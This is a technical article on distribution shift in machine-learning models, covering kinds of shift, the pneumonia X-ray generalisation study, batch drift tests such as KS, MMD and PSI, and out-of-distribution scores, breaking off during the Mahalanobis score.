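# Distribution shift in machine-learning models: detection, correction and their limits

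## What distribution shift is

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of the data a machine-learning model learned from and that of the data it receives in use. A model is a rule fitted to examples, such as X-rays with diagnoses attached, and fitting does not guarantee that the rule holds for examples from a different distribution. When the rule stops holding, the software usually raises no error and continues to return predictions in the same format, but more of them are wrong.

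One of the clearest cases of distribution shift comes from hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and the Indiana University network. They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested each on images kept out of training. They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that the network gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

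| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

Both single-hospital networks did clearly worse at the other training hospital. Their performance also dropped at Indiana, but by too little to distinguish from chance. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so a real drop could easily have gone undetected.

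In the bottom row, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled images but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. This is probably because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's. Most positives in the pool therefore came from Mount Sinai and most negatives from NIH, and ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. A network can use the same shortcut, because the hospital can be identified from the image. When Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, it was right on more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images, helped by the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the frame.

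To check the shortcut, the researchers built five cohorts of 20,000 patients with the same overall pneumonia rate and changed only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. The network trained with a 5% rate at each hospital scored 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 at Indiana. The one trained with 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH scored 0.899 on pooled images and 0.641 at Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, but anyone choosing between these two networks by their pooled scores would have picked the one that did no better at Indiana, and probably did worse.

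### Source, target, risk and support

The source is the setting that supplied the training data, and the target is the setting where people use the model. If the source is a hospital, the target can be another hospital or the same one later. P denotes the source distribution, Q the target distribution, X the input and Y the label. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 classifier reached an AUROC of 0.76 on one set of X-rays and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, for which collection ran eleven months longer.

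A loss function L puts a penalty on each prediction, for instance 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The risk of a model f is its average loss under a stated distribution:

R_P(f) = E_P[L(Y, f(X))] in the source, and R_Q(f) = E_Q[L(Y, f(X))] in the target.

With the 0-or-1 penalty, risk is simply the error rate.

Developers normally estimate risk by holding back part of the source data and scoring the model on it. This catches a model that has only memorised its training examples, and the networks in the pneumonia study had passed that check. But every held-out example comes from P, so a larger held-out set gives a more precise estimate of R_P and no information about R_Q. If the target reversed every label, a model with a perfect held-out score would be wrong on every target example, but its held-out score would not change. In *Dataset Shift*, a lecture for an MIT course on machine learning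 for healthcare, Sontag lists doing well on an arbitrary target under the heading "An Impossible Problem". Linking the two risks requires an assumption about how P and Q are related, or data about Q.

A common assumption is that the source support covers the target support, where the support of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it. Every input that is possible in the target must then also be possible in the source, so q(x) > 0 implies p(x) > 0, where p is the source density and q is the target density. The assumption fails if a model is trained only on adults and a clinic uses it on infants. Sontag states that if coverage holds and the chance of each label given the input is the same in both settings, a learner with unlimited source data can reach the lowest error that any predictor could have on the target. In practice data is limited, and seeing an input twice in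 training is not much better than never seeing it. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, requires coverage for inputs and labels jointly and calls it "a rather strong assumption".

### Covariate, label and concept shift

A joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y).

The left-hand factorisation describes drawing an input and then a label for it, while the right-hand one describes drawing a label first and then an input given that label. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

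Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given an input stays the same: Q(X) ≠ P(X), while Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X). In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer five years ahead from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily but not the cancer risk of a person with a given habit.

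Under **label shift**, the frequency of the labels changes but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, so Q(Y) ≠ P(Y) while Q(X|Y) = P(X|Y). *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two hospitals where a disease occurs at different rates but produces the same symptoms.

Under **concept shift**, the probability of a label given the same input changes, so Q(Y|X) ≠ P(Y|X). In an example from Sontag's lecture, the diagnostic threshold for diabetes fell in 1997 from 140 to 126 milligrams of fasting glucose per decilitre of blood, so a patient at 130 was newly classed as diabetic even though their glucose level had not changed.

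The remedy depends on which of these has happened. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes a company that forecasts demand for a household product by asking a language model to answer in place of shoppers. If the simulated panel contains too many young urban shoppers, the company can give them less weight. If the language model also overstates how keen young urban shoppers are to buy, changing the weights does not correct that error.

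The names for these shifts are less settled than the equations. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, complained that authors used different names for one concept and one name for different concepts. They call label shift "prior probability shift" and reserve "concept shift" for the pure case in which P(X) does not change. Usage remains inconsistent. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) fixed. But P(Y) is the sum of P(Y|x)P(x) over all inputs x, so if P(Y|X) is fixed, P(Y) can change only if P(X) changes, which is covariate shift. The equation in a paper is therefore a more reliable guide than the name to which shift the paper addresses.

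### One change under two descriptions

A diagnostic test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity comes out positive for 90% of ill people and negative for 90% of healthy people. A doctor with a positive result wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of people with positive results who are ill.

A test that detects 90% of ill people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people can have very different predictive values in different populations. Among 1,000 people at 20% prevalence, 180 of the 200 ill people and 80 of the 800 healthy people test positive, so the positive predictive value is 180/260, or 69%. At 2% prevalence, 18 of the 20 ill people and 98 of the 980 healthy people test positive, and the value drops to 18/116, or 16%.

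If the joint distribution is written as P(Y)P(X|Y), with the test result as the input X, the change is label shift, because illness became rarer while the test's behaviour on ill and healthy people stayed the same. When the same distribution is written as P(X)P(Y|X), both factors change. Positive results fall from 26% of the total to 11.6%, and the chance of illness given a positive result falls from 69% to 16%, which meets the broad definition of concept shift. Both descriptions are correct, but calling the change label shift is also a claim about which part of the process stayed the same.

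Unlabelled data are not enough to check that claim. Suppose a new clinic knows only that 11.6% of its test results are positive. If it assumes label shift, it estimates a prevalence of 2%. If it assumes covariate shift, it keeps the old chances of illness, 69% after a positive result and 2.7% after a negative one, and estimates a prevalence of 10.4%, about five times as high. Tasche (2023) notes that the observed inputs cannot distinguish between joint distributions that match them equally well, so the analyst has to bring in a constraint from outside the data. That constraint usually comes from causal direction. A stable P(X|Y) is plausible when Y causes X, as disease causes symptoms, and a stable P(Y|X) is plausible when X causes Y, as smoking causes cancer. Moreno-Torres and colleagues build this into their definitions by restricting each term to problems with the matching causal direction.

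In the X-ray study, a difference in prevalence greatly changed the share of alarms that were correct. Zech and colleagues set the alarm threshold separately at each hospital to catch 95% of cases. The NIH-trained network had similar specificity at both hospitals, 25% at NIH and 21% at Mount Sinai, yet 1.5% of its alarms were correct at NIH and 40% at Mount Sinai. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, because it compares ill patients with healthy ones regardless of how many there are of each. If prevalence had been the only difference between the hospitals, each network's AUROC would have been the same at both. The Mount Sinai network's AUROC fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at NIH, so something besides prevalence also differed.

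### When no factor stays fixed

In *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) study hospitals whose patients fall into the same subgroups in different proportions, with no record of which patients belong to which subgroup. In an invented example of this problem, 10% of people in subgroup A are ill and a test catches 90% of them, while 40% of people in subgroup B are ill and the test catches 60% of them. The test's specificity is 90% in both subgroups. Four-fifths of the source population is in A, and four-fifths of the target population is in B.

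Across the whole population, the test's sensitivity falls from 75% in the source to 62% in the target, so P(X|Y) has changed. Its positive predictive value rises from 59% to 76%, so P(Y|X) has changed too. The overall rates of illness and of positive results also change. Within each subgroup, all of these quantities stay the same. The shift is not a pure case of any of the three kinds, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show that a correction designed for covariate shift and one designed for label shift each leave an error.

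The shift in the invented example is also not a combination of label shift and covariate shift. Tasche's 2026 paper analyses such combinations, in which the ratio of target to source probability is a function of the input times a function of the label, h(x)g(y). No product of that form fits the example, where the ratio is 1.75 for ill people who test positive, 3.25 for ill people who test negative, and 0.79 for healthy people whatever their result.

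In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that shifts in both factors were rarer than the pure kinds, and considered them "impossible to solve". Butler and colleagues now say they are more common than not in healthcare. The pneumonia study supports the later view. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines, used on inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images also counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist had raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Patients, equipment and the meaning of the label all differed at once, and Zech and colleagues could not say how much each contributed.

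### Alarms and remedies

The false-alarm rate of a shift-detection method is how often it signals when nothing has changed, and its power is how often it signals when something has. Neither means much alone, since a method that always signals has perfect power but also a 100% false-alarm rate. A daily check with a 5% false-alarm rate will signal about 18 times a year in a hospital where nothing has changed. Power also depends on the size of the shift and the number of cases, so a check that reliably catches a large shift in a thousand cases may miss a small shift in fifty cases.

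Hidetoshi Shimodaira named covariate shift in 2000 and proposed giving more weight to training examples from regions where target inputs are common. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), which grew out of a 2006 workshop, brought together research on the problem, and Storkey's opening chapter sorted the kinds of shift by cause. Amodei and colleagues presented distribution shift as an AI safety problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They wanted models to often perform well on the new distribution and to detect when they are performing badly. They were particularly concerned that the covariate shift assumption is untestable, because a system that relies on it can fail silently.

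*Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) divides remedies into reactive and proactive methods. Reactive methods adjust the model using data from the target, often without labels. Proactive methods use no target data and try to train a model that will work well in settings nobody has sampled yet. For the X-ray detector, a team using a reactive method would collect images from the new hospital and weight the training images to resemble them. Under the proactive approach described in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2022), the team might specify beforehand that scanner manufacturer, image orientation and colour encoding may all differ, and train a model whose predictions do not depend on them.

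The reactive team cannot start until the new hospital can provide data, and it must start again at the next hospital. The proactive team must know in advance what to put on the list. Zech and colleagues learned only afterwards, by looking through images by hand, that Mount Sinai's emergency department used a different manufacturer's machines from the wards, and that the archive stored those machines' images with the colours inverted.

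## Detecting a change across a batch of inputs

A team can look for shift without labels by comparing a window of recent inputs with a reference sample of inputs kept from the source. A two-sample test measures how far apart the two samples are. Its null hypothesis is that P(X) = Q(X), and the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. The team raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a significance level, usually 5%. That level is the false-alarm rate of a single test.

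Because the comparison uses inputs alone, it cannot reveal a pure concept shift, such as the 1997 change in the diagnostic threshold for diabetes.

### Four ways to compare two samples

For one numerical feature, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. Let F(x) be the share of a sample with a value of x or less. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' curves:

D = max over x of |F_reference(x) − F_window(x)|.

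If every patient in the reference sample is under 60 and half of those in the window are over 60, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance D is at least 0.5. Tonguz and Taschin (2025) explain in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* that, for large samples, the distribution of D under the null hypothesis does not depend on the shape of the reference distribution. One table of thresholds therefore works for every continuous feature.

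A model with K features needs K such tests, and at the 5% level 20 unchanged features give one false alarm on average. With the Bonferroni correction, an alarm requires at least one p-value below 5% divided by K, which is about 0.00006 for the 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image. This raises the threshold on D by about two-thirds, and bringing it back down takes 2.8 times as many inputs. Testing features one by one also misses changes in how they vary together. If height and weight became unrelated but each kept its own distribution, every D would stay near 0. For this reason Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, recommend feature-by-feature tests only where nobody expects the correlations to change.

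Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs. It needs a kernel k, a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. A common one is k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. With m reference inputs x and n window inputs x′, the standard estimate is

MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(x′_i, x′_j) − [2/(mn)] Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, x′_j).

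The estimate of MMD² (squared maximum mean discrepancy) is the average similarity between inputs within the reference sample, plus the average within the window, minus twice the average between the two. If these averages are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, the estimate is 0.6. Without a shift, pairs with one input from each sample are about as similar as pairs from the same sample, so the estimate is near 0. To get a p-value, the analyst pools the inputs, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recomputes MMD², and repeats this hundreds of times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a value at least as large as the original estimate. The amount of computation grows with the number of pairs, which is about 200 million for two samples of 10,000.

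Another approach is to train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. The analyst splits both samples in half, trains on the first halves, and measures accuracy on the second. If the distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than 50% except by luck. Getting at least 59 of 100 held-out inputs right has a probability of about 4% under guessing, so it counts as a detection at the 5% level. The drawback is that half the data goes into training. But the analyst can also look at the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to the window, which gives a first idea of what has changed.

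The last approach reuses the model that is already in service. A classifier with ten classes turns each image into ten probabilities, and the analyst runs a KS test on each of the ten, with a Bonferroni correction for ten tests instead of 784. Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed testing a model's outputs in 2018, under the name black box shift detection, and they had label shift in mind. Under label shift, the frequency of each predicted class is

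Q(prediction = i) = Σ_j P(prediction = i | Y = j) Q(Y = j).

The probabilities of each prediction given each true label form the model's confusion matrix, which label shift leaves unchanged. If this matrix is invertible, any change in the label distribution also changes the distribution of predictions. *MAGDiff* (2023) notes that detecting shift from the model's outputs also tends to work under covariate shift, but without this guarantee. The method cannot detect a change in the inputs that leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged.

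### The founding comparison

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) compared these tests on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They took the reference sample from held-out source images and altered the test images in ten ways. They added noise at three strengths, applied rotations, shifts and zooms at three strengths, made tiny adversarial changes designed to cause errors, removed images of one class, and combined some of these. Most alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. They drew between 10 and 10,000 test images, tested at the 5% significance level, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

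The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected, averaged over both collections and all the alterations. The autoencoder is an untrained network that compresses each image to 32 numbers.

| Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on raw pixels | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| KS on the model's output probabilities | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
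| Chi-squared test on predicted classes | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Classifier trained to tell samples apart | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| MMD on raw pixels | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | not run |
| MMD on autoencoder outputs | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| MMD on the model's output probabilities | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.50 | not run |

Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) tests on the network's output probabilities did best overall. Training had probably taught the network to keep the features that separate the classes and discard much of the rest, and most of the simulated shifts disturbed the features it kept. Having fewer numbers to test cannot be the whole reason, because KS tests on 32 principal components, a standard way to compress data, caught 36% of shifts at 100 images, no more than KS tests on all the raw pixels. The network's degree of confidence also mattered, since keeping only the predicted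 class cut detection at 100 images from 47% to 22%.

The averages combine shifts with very different detection rates. With 100 images, the best-performing method detected 63% of strong-noise cases and 3% of weak-noise cases. With 10,000 images, it still detected only 10% of the weak-noise cases. The method also detected an unplanned shift between MNIST's official training and test sets, which are supposed to be random draws from one source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and a KS test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference is real, but it did not harm the classifier.

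NeurIPS reviewers objected that *Failing Loudly* (2019) covered only images, had no data arriving over time, included no competing method from outside two-sample testing, and averaged results over two very different collections. Later results support the last objection. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), Pullu, Arslan and colleagues reran three of the tests, two KS variants and MMD, and came within 0.03 to 0.05 of the original detection rates on average, but also reported the two collections separately. At 1,000 images, all three tests caught every combined image-and-label shift on MNIST but only about 60% of them on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10's adversarial images, both KS variants caught none and MMD caught 7%. The rerun did not include KS tests on output probabilities.

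### What later comparisons found

The result broadly held with bigger images and stronger networks. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with windows of 10 to 1,000 images. KS tests on output probabilities came second to the paper's own method. With a ResNet-50 network, the KS tests' AUROC for telling shifted windows from unshifted ones was 0.61 at 10 images, 0.87 at 50 and 0.99 at 500.

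The winning method uses source images to set a series of confidence thresholds, each exceeded by a known share of those images. It raises an alarm if too few images in the window exceed them. It scored 0.78 with windows of 10 images and 0.95 with windows of 50. It stores only ten thresholds and their bounds, so a check took less than a millisecond, compared with 95 seconds for the KS tests with a simulated reference set of a million images. But it responds only to a fall in confidence, so it would miss a shift that made the network wrongly more confident.

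Other comparisons favour other tests. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) reran the *Failing Loudly* benchmark and found that a test learned from the data did very well, particularly with large samples. In medical imaging, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) reports that MMD did worse than output tests and trained classifiers. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) found that the best distance depended on whether the mean, variance or covariance had changed. A team does not know in advance which of these will change, so the test that did best in a published benchmark may not be the best one for its data.

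### How large the window should be

For two samples of n inputs each, the KS threshold at the 5% level is about 1.36√(2/n). It is 0.19 for n = 100 and 0.006 for n = 100,000.

If one-tenth of the inputs change, for instance because one of a hospital's ten scanners breaks, the new distribution function is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times that of the broken scanner's images. It therefore differs from the old one by at most 0.1, however badly the scanner distorts its images. With a window of 100 inputs, the test will usually miss this change, because 0.1 is well below the threshold of 0.19. With 370 inputs, the threshold drops to 0.1, and the test detects a difference of 0.1 about half the time. Detecting it nine times in ten takes roughly 800 inputs. With 100,000 inputs, the test will almost certainly detect it, but it will also signal when 1% of the inputs have moved from one end of the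 range to the other, which may not affect the model's accuracy.

The same arithmetic explains one of the weaker results in *Failing Loudly*. With 10,000 images and ten outputs to test, the corrected threshold is about 0.024. Removing 10% of the images of one class changes the distribution by at most 0.009, removing half changes it by 0.05, and removing all changes it by 0.1. Only the last two exceed the threshold, so a good test should detect about two-thirds of these cases. The KS tests on output probabilities detected 70%.

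A sensible order of work is therefore to decide first what size of change matters, and then to calculate the window. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, gives formulas for doing so when the inputs fall into categories. Industrial teams often do something cruder. They sort a feature into bins and compute the population stability index,

PSI = Σ_j (p_j − q_j) log(p_j/q_j),

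where p_j and q_j are the shares of the reference sample and the window in bin j. By convention a PSI below 0.10 means little change and one of 0.25 or more calls for action. Ba points out that these cut-offs have no statistical basis, because the values that chance produces depend on the number of bins and the sample sizes.

With ten bins, a large reference sample and a window of 50 inputs, the population stability index (PSI) averages about 0.18 by chance alone. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no shift and an alarm level of 0.2. The PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 people a day, on 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two days with 200.

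### The delay before an alarm

A larger window takes longer to fill. In a sliding window, which drops the oldest input whenever a new one arrives, old data also dilute the new after a change. If a change would produce a D of 0.3 in a window of entirely new data, then, ignoring sampling noise, a window of 100 crosses its threshold of 0.19 after 64 new inputs, while a window of 1,000 crosses its threshold of 0.06 after about 200. If the change would produce a D of only 0.1, the larger window crosses its threshold after about 600 inputs, and the smaller one never does. Small windows thus detect large changes faster but miss small ones, so a team that worries about both may need two windows.

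In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) measured part of this trade-off on aerial photographs like those drones take. They trained three networks on one collection of scenes and applied them to two others. The smallest network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on one of the new collections. They then tested windows of 16, 32 and 64 images with methods from the open-source monitoring packages Alibi-Detect and NannyML.

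Detection generally improved with larger windows, but the size of the improvement varied widely. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the gaps between two distribution functions instead of taking the largest, detected most shifts even with windows of 16 images. A test based on Hellinger distance detected few until the window was larger. The detection rate is the share of shifted windows that set off an alarm, so an oversensitive test would also score well. The KS test ran faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML.

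The delays that Almansour and Tonguz report include computing time but not the wait for the window to fill, which is longer in most uses. A window of 64 images fills in about a minute at one image per second, but takes about two months at one image per day.

Gradual change raises a further difficulty. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) give the example of a quantity whose mean climbs from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. If an analyst cuts the record in the middle and compares the halves, the means differ by about 5, and no cut recovers both the true starting distribution and the true final one. They also point out that real data rarely include a record of when a shift occurred, so nobody can check whether an alarm was right. This is a fair criticism of treating each alarm as marking when a shift occurred, but it matters less if the alarm only prompts someone to look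 at the data.

### Testing every day

A daily test at the 5% level has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 30 days without a shift, if the days are independent. If a model handles 1,000 inputs a day and runs a check after each one, a false-alarm rate of one per 100 checks produces about ten false alarms a day. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance over time* (2020) suggests that users may need a rate closer to one per 5,000 checks before they trust an alarm.

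Ba proposes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead of the Bonferroni correction when many features are tested on the same day. The analyst ranks the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 5%/K, and flags its feature and all those ranked before it. On average, at most 5% of the flags are false, provided the tests are independent or positively related. This guarantee is weaker than Bonferroni's, but the procedure has more power when several features have changed.

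The tables in Singh's paper list identical counts with and without the Bonferroni correction for all three tests that used it, so they do not support Singh's statement that the correction substantially reduced false alarms in the simulation.

Neither correction accounts for repeating the test over time. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) uses simulation to set a separate threshold for each time step, so that the average time to a false alarm matches a chosen target and the risk of one stays the same at every step. Sequential tests by betting are another option. It also helps to equalise detectors' false alarms before comparing them. *What Changed?* (2026) does this by adjusting each detector until it raises no alarms on a set of unchanging data streams.

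### Nights, weekends and seasons

Many changes in the inputs are expected. A wildlife camera's night-time images differ from a reference sample that covers day and night, so a standard test would raise an alarm every evening. Operators often respond by making the test less sensitive, which also hides the changes they care about.

*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) proposes testing whether the inputs have changed given their context, such as the hour or the weather. In the paper's example, a night-time batch made up entirely of wolves and owls should not raise an alarm, but a daytime batch containing owls should. The method estimates the MMD between reference and recent inputs at each context, then averages over the contexts that occur in the recent batch. Ordinary shuffling would mix day with night and give the wrong p-value, so the method fits a model of how likely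 an input is to come from the recent batch given its context, and reassigns inputs to the two groups with those probabilities.

This works only for contexts that were recorded and that appear in the reference sample. For example, if a system was trained on data from March to September, it has no earlier winter data to compare with the inputs from its first winter in use.

### Many features

Distances become less informative as the number of features grows, and kernel tests lose power. *Unsupervised and explainable authorization of change point in multivariate industrial data* (2026) found that detection was already poor in short windows and declined further as features were added. The usual remedy is to compress the inputs before testing, for example into a trained model's output probabilities, but compression can discard the feature that changed. A test on all features at once can also miss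 a change in just one. In Singh's simulation, MMD almost never detected a shift in people's ages alone, while KS tests detected the largest such shift on up to 90% of days.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares every pair of rows, so its computing time grows with the square of the number of rows. Pullu and colleagues made the time grow in proportion to the number of rows by replacing these comparisons with averages of 200 random wave-shaped functions of the inputs, known as random Fourier features. They tested the method on 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, dividing the data into 50 consecutive blocks and altering an artificial label column in the later ones. When the alteration flipped 5% to 10% of the labels overall, the method flagged 80% of the altered blocks and 3% of the others. When it flipped less than 0.6%, the method flagged none of the altered blocks.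 The alteration changed no other column, so the method could detect it only because the researchers had included the label column in the test.

### What to compare with

In the same project, a poorly chosen reference sample ruined a set of tests. Pullu and colleagues also ran KS tests column by column, and these raised an alarm at every block, even those before the alteration. Two columns held identification numbers, one of them with 5.9 million distinct values. The reference sample was the first 10,000 rows of one table, and each window was the first 20,000 rows of a block from another, so the two contained systematically different numbers. This produced a D of about 0.20 whether or not anything had changed, compared with about 0.06 for the real alteration. Pullu and colleagues suggest drawing both samples in the same way or dropping such columns, but they have not yet tested which would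 have solved the problem. Cleaning the table does not help with ordinary daily variation, which caused a spike in every test when one block ran into daytime traffic.

For tests on a model's outputs, the reference should also come from source data that the model did not train on, as it did in *Failing Loudly*. A network is usually more confident on its training examples, and the test would report that difference as a shift.

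The team must also decide whether the reference should move with time. If the reference is always last week's data and the distribution function moves by 0.01 a week, D is only 0.01 at each check, even after the function has moved by 0.26 over half a year. With a frozen reference, D reflects the total change. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, chose a frozen reference for this reason, although this requires an initial period for collecting it. *What Changed?* keeps the reference fixed until an alarm, then replaces it with recent data. This stops the same change from setting off alarms indefinitely, but if nobody has fixed the model, its errors will continue without further alarms.

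## Deciding whether a single input is out of distribution

A monitor that checks inputs one at a time tests whether a particular X-ray came from somewhere other than the source. Its result can differ from that of a batch test. If the share of patients over 70 rises from 10% to 30%, a batch test with a large enough window will detect the change, but no single X-ray is unusual, because the training data included many patients over 70. Conversely, one X-ray of a dog among 10,000 X-rays of people moves a KS statistic by at most 0.0001, even though nobody should use the model on that image.

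An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input drawn from a distribution other than the training distribution. Suppose a share α of inputs comes from a foreign distribution with density r(x), and the rest from the source, with density p(x). Bayes' rule gives

P(OOD | x) = α r(x) / [α r(x) + (1 − α) p(x)].

Developers have samples from p but usually know neither α nor r. Practical methods therefore replace this probability with a score that needs only source data, and researchers disagree about whether such a replacement can work.

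An input can be rare without being out of distribution (OOD). Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, treat OOD detection as a search for points in regions of low density. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example where this goes wrong. If a source has 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, and dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A density score therefore makes an ordinary dog look far more out of distribution than an ordinary cat.

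A model can classify an out-of-distribution (OOD) input correctly and still misclassify an in-distribution one. For example, a model trained on handwritten digits may read a typed 7 correctly but misread a smudged handwritten one. An error is guaranteed only when the input belongs to a class the model has no label for, such as an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Researchers call this a semantic shift.

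### Four scores

A neural classifier with K classes turns an input into a list of features h(x), and the features into K numbers f_1, …, f_K, called logits. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the simplest score is the largest of them:

MSP(x) = max_k p_k(x), where p_k(x) = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j).

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the maximum softmax probability to detect out-of-distribution and misclassified inputs, because it tends to be lower on them than on correctly classified ones. It can be useful even when it is high on out-of-distribution inputs. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but most real digits scored higher, so the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 0.90. The AUROC was 0.95 for telling CIFAR-10 photographs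 from photographs of scenes, but only 0.61 for a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on blogs, whose style is close to that of newspapers.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of (10, 0, 0) and (4, −6, −6) give identical probabilities, although the overall level has dropped by 6. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps that level:

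E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(f_k/T),

where T is a constant, usually 1. High energy suggests a foreign input. With T = 1, log MSP(x) = E(x) + max_k f_k, so the softmax score is the energy plus a term that tends to cancel it. In one example a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

Liu and colleagues argue that low energy corresponds to high input density, because training lowers the energy of training examples. The standard training loss does not guarantee this, since adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not its loss. The case for using energy to detect out-of-distribution inputs is therefore mainly empirical.

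To compare scores, researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of source inputs pass, then report FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that also pass. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on six OOD image collections, the energy score reduced the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell slightly on house numbers. Even at an FPR95 of 33%, most alarms can be false when OOD inputs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the monitor flags 67 of them along with 495 source inputs, so only 12% of its alarms are correct.

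A score can also use the features directly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes, then take the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = max_c −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

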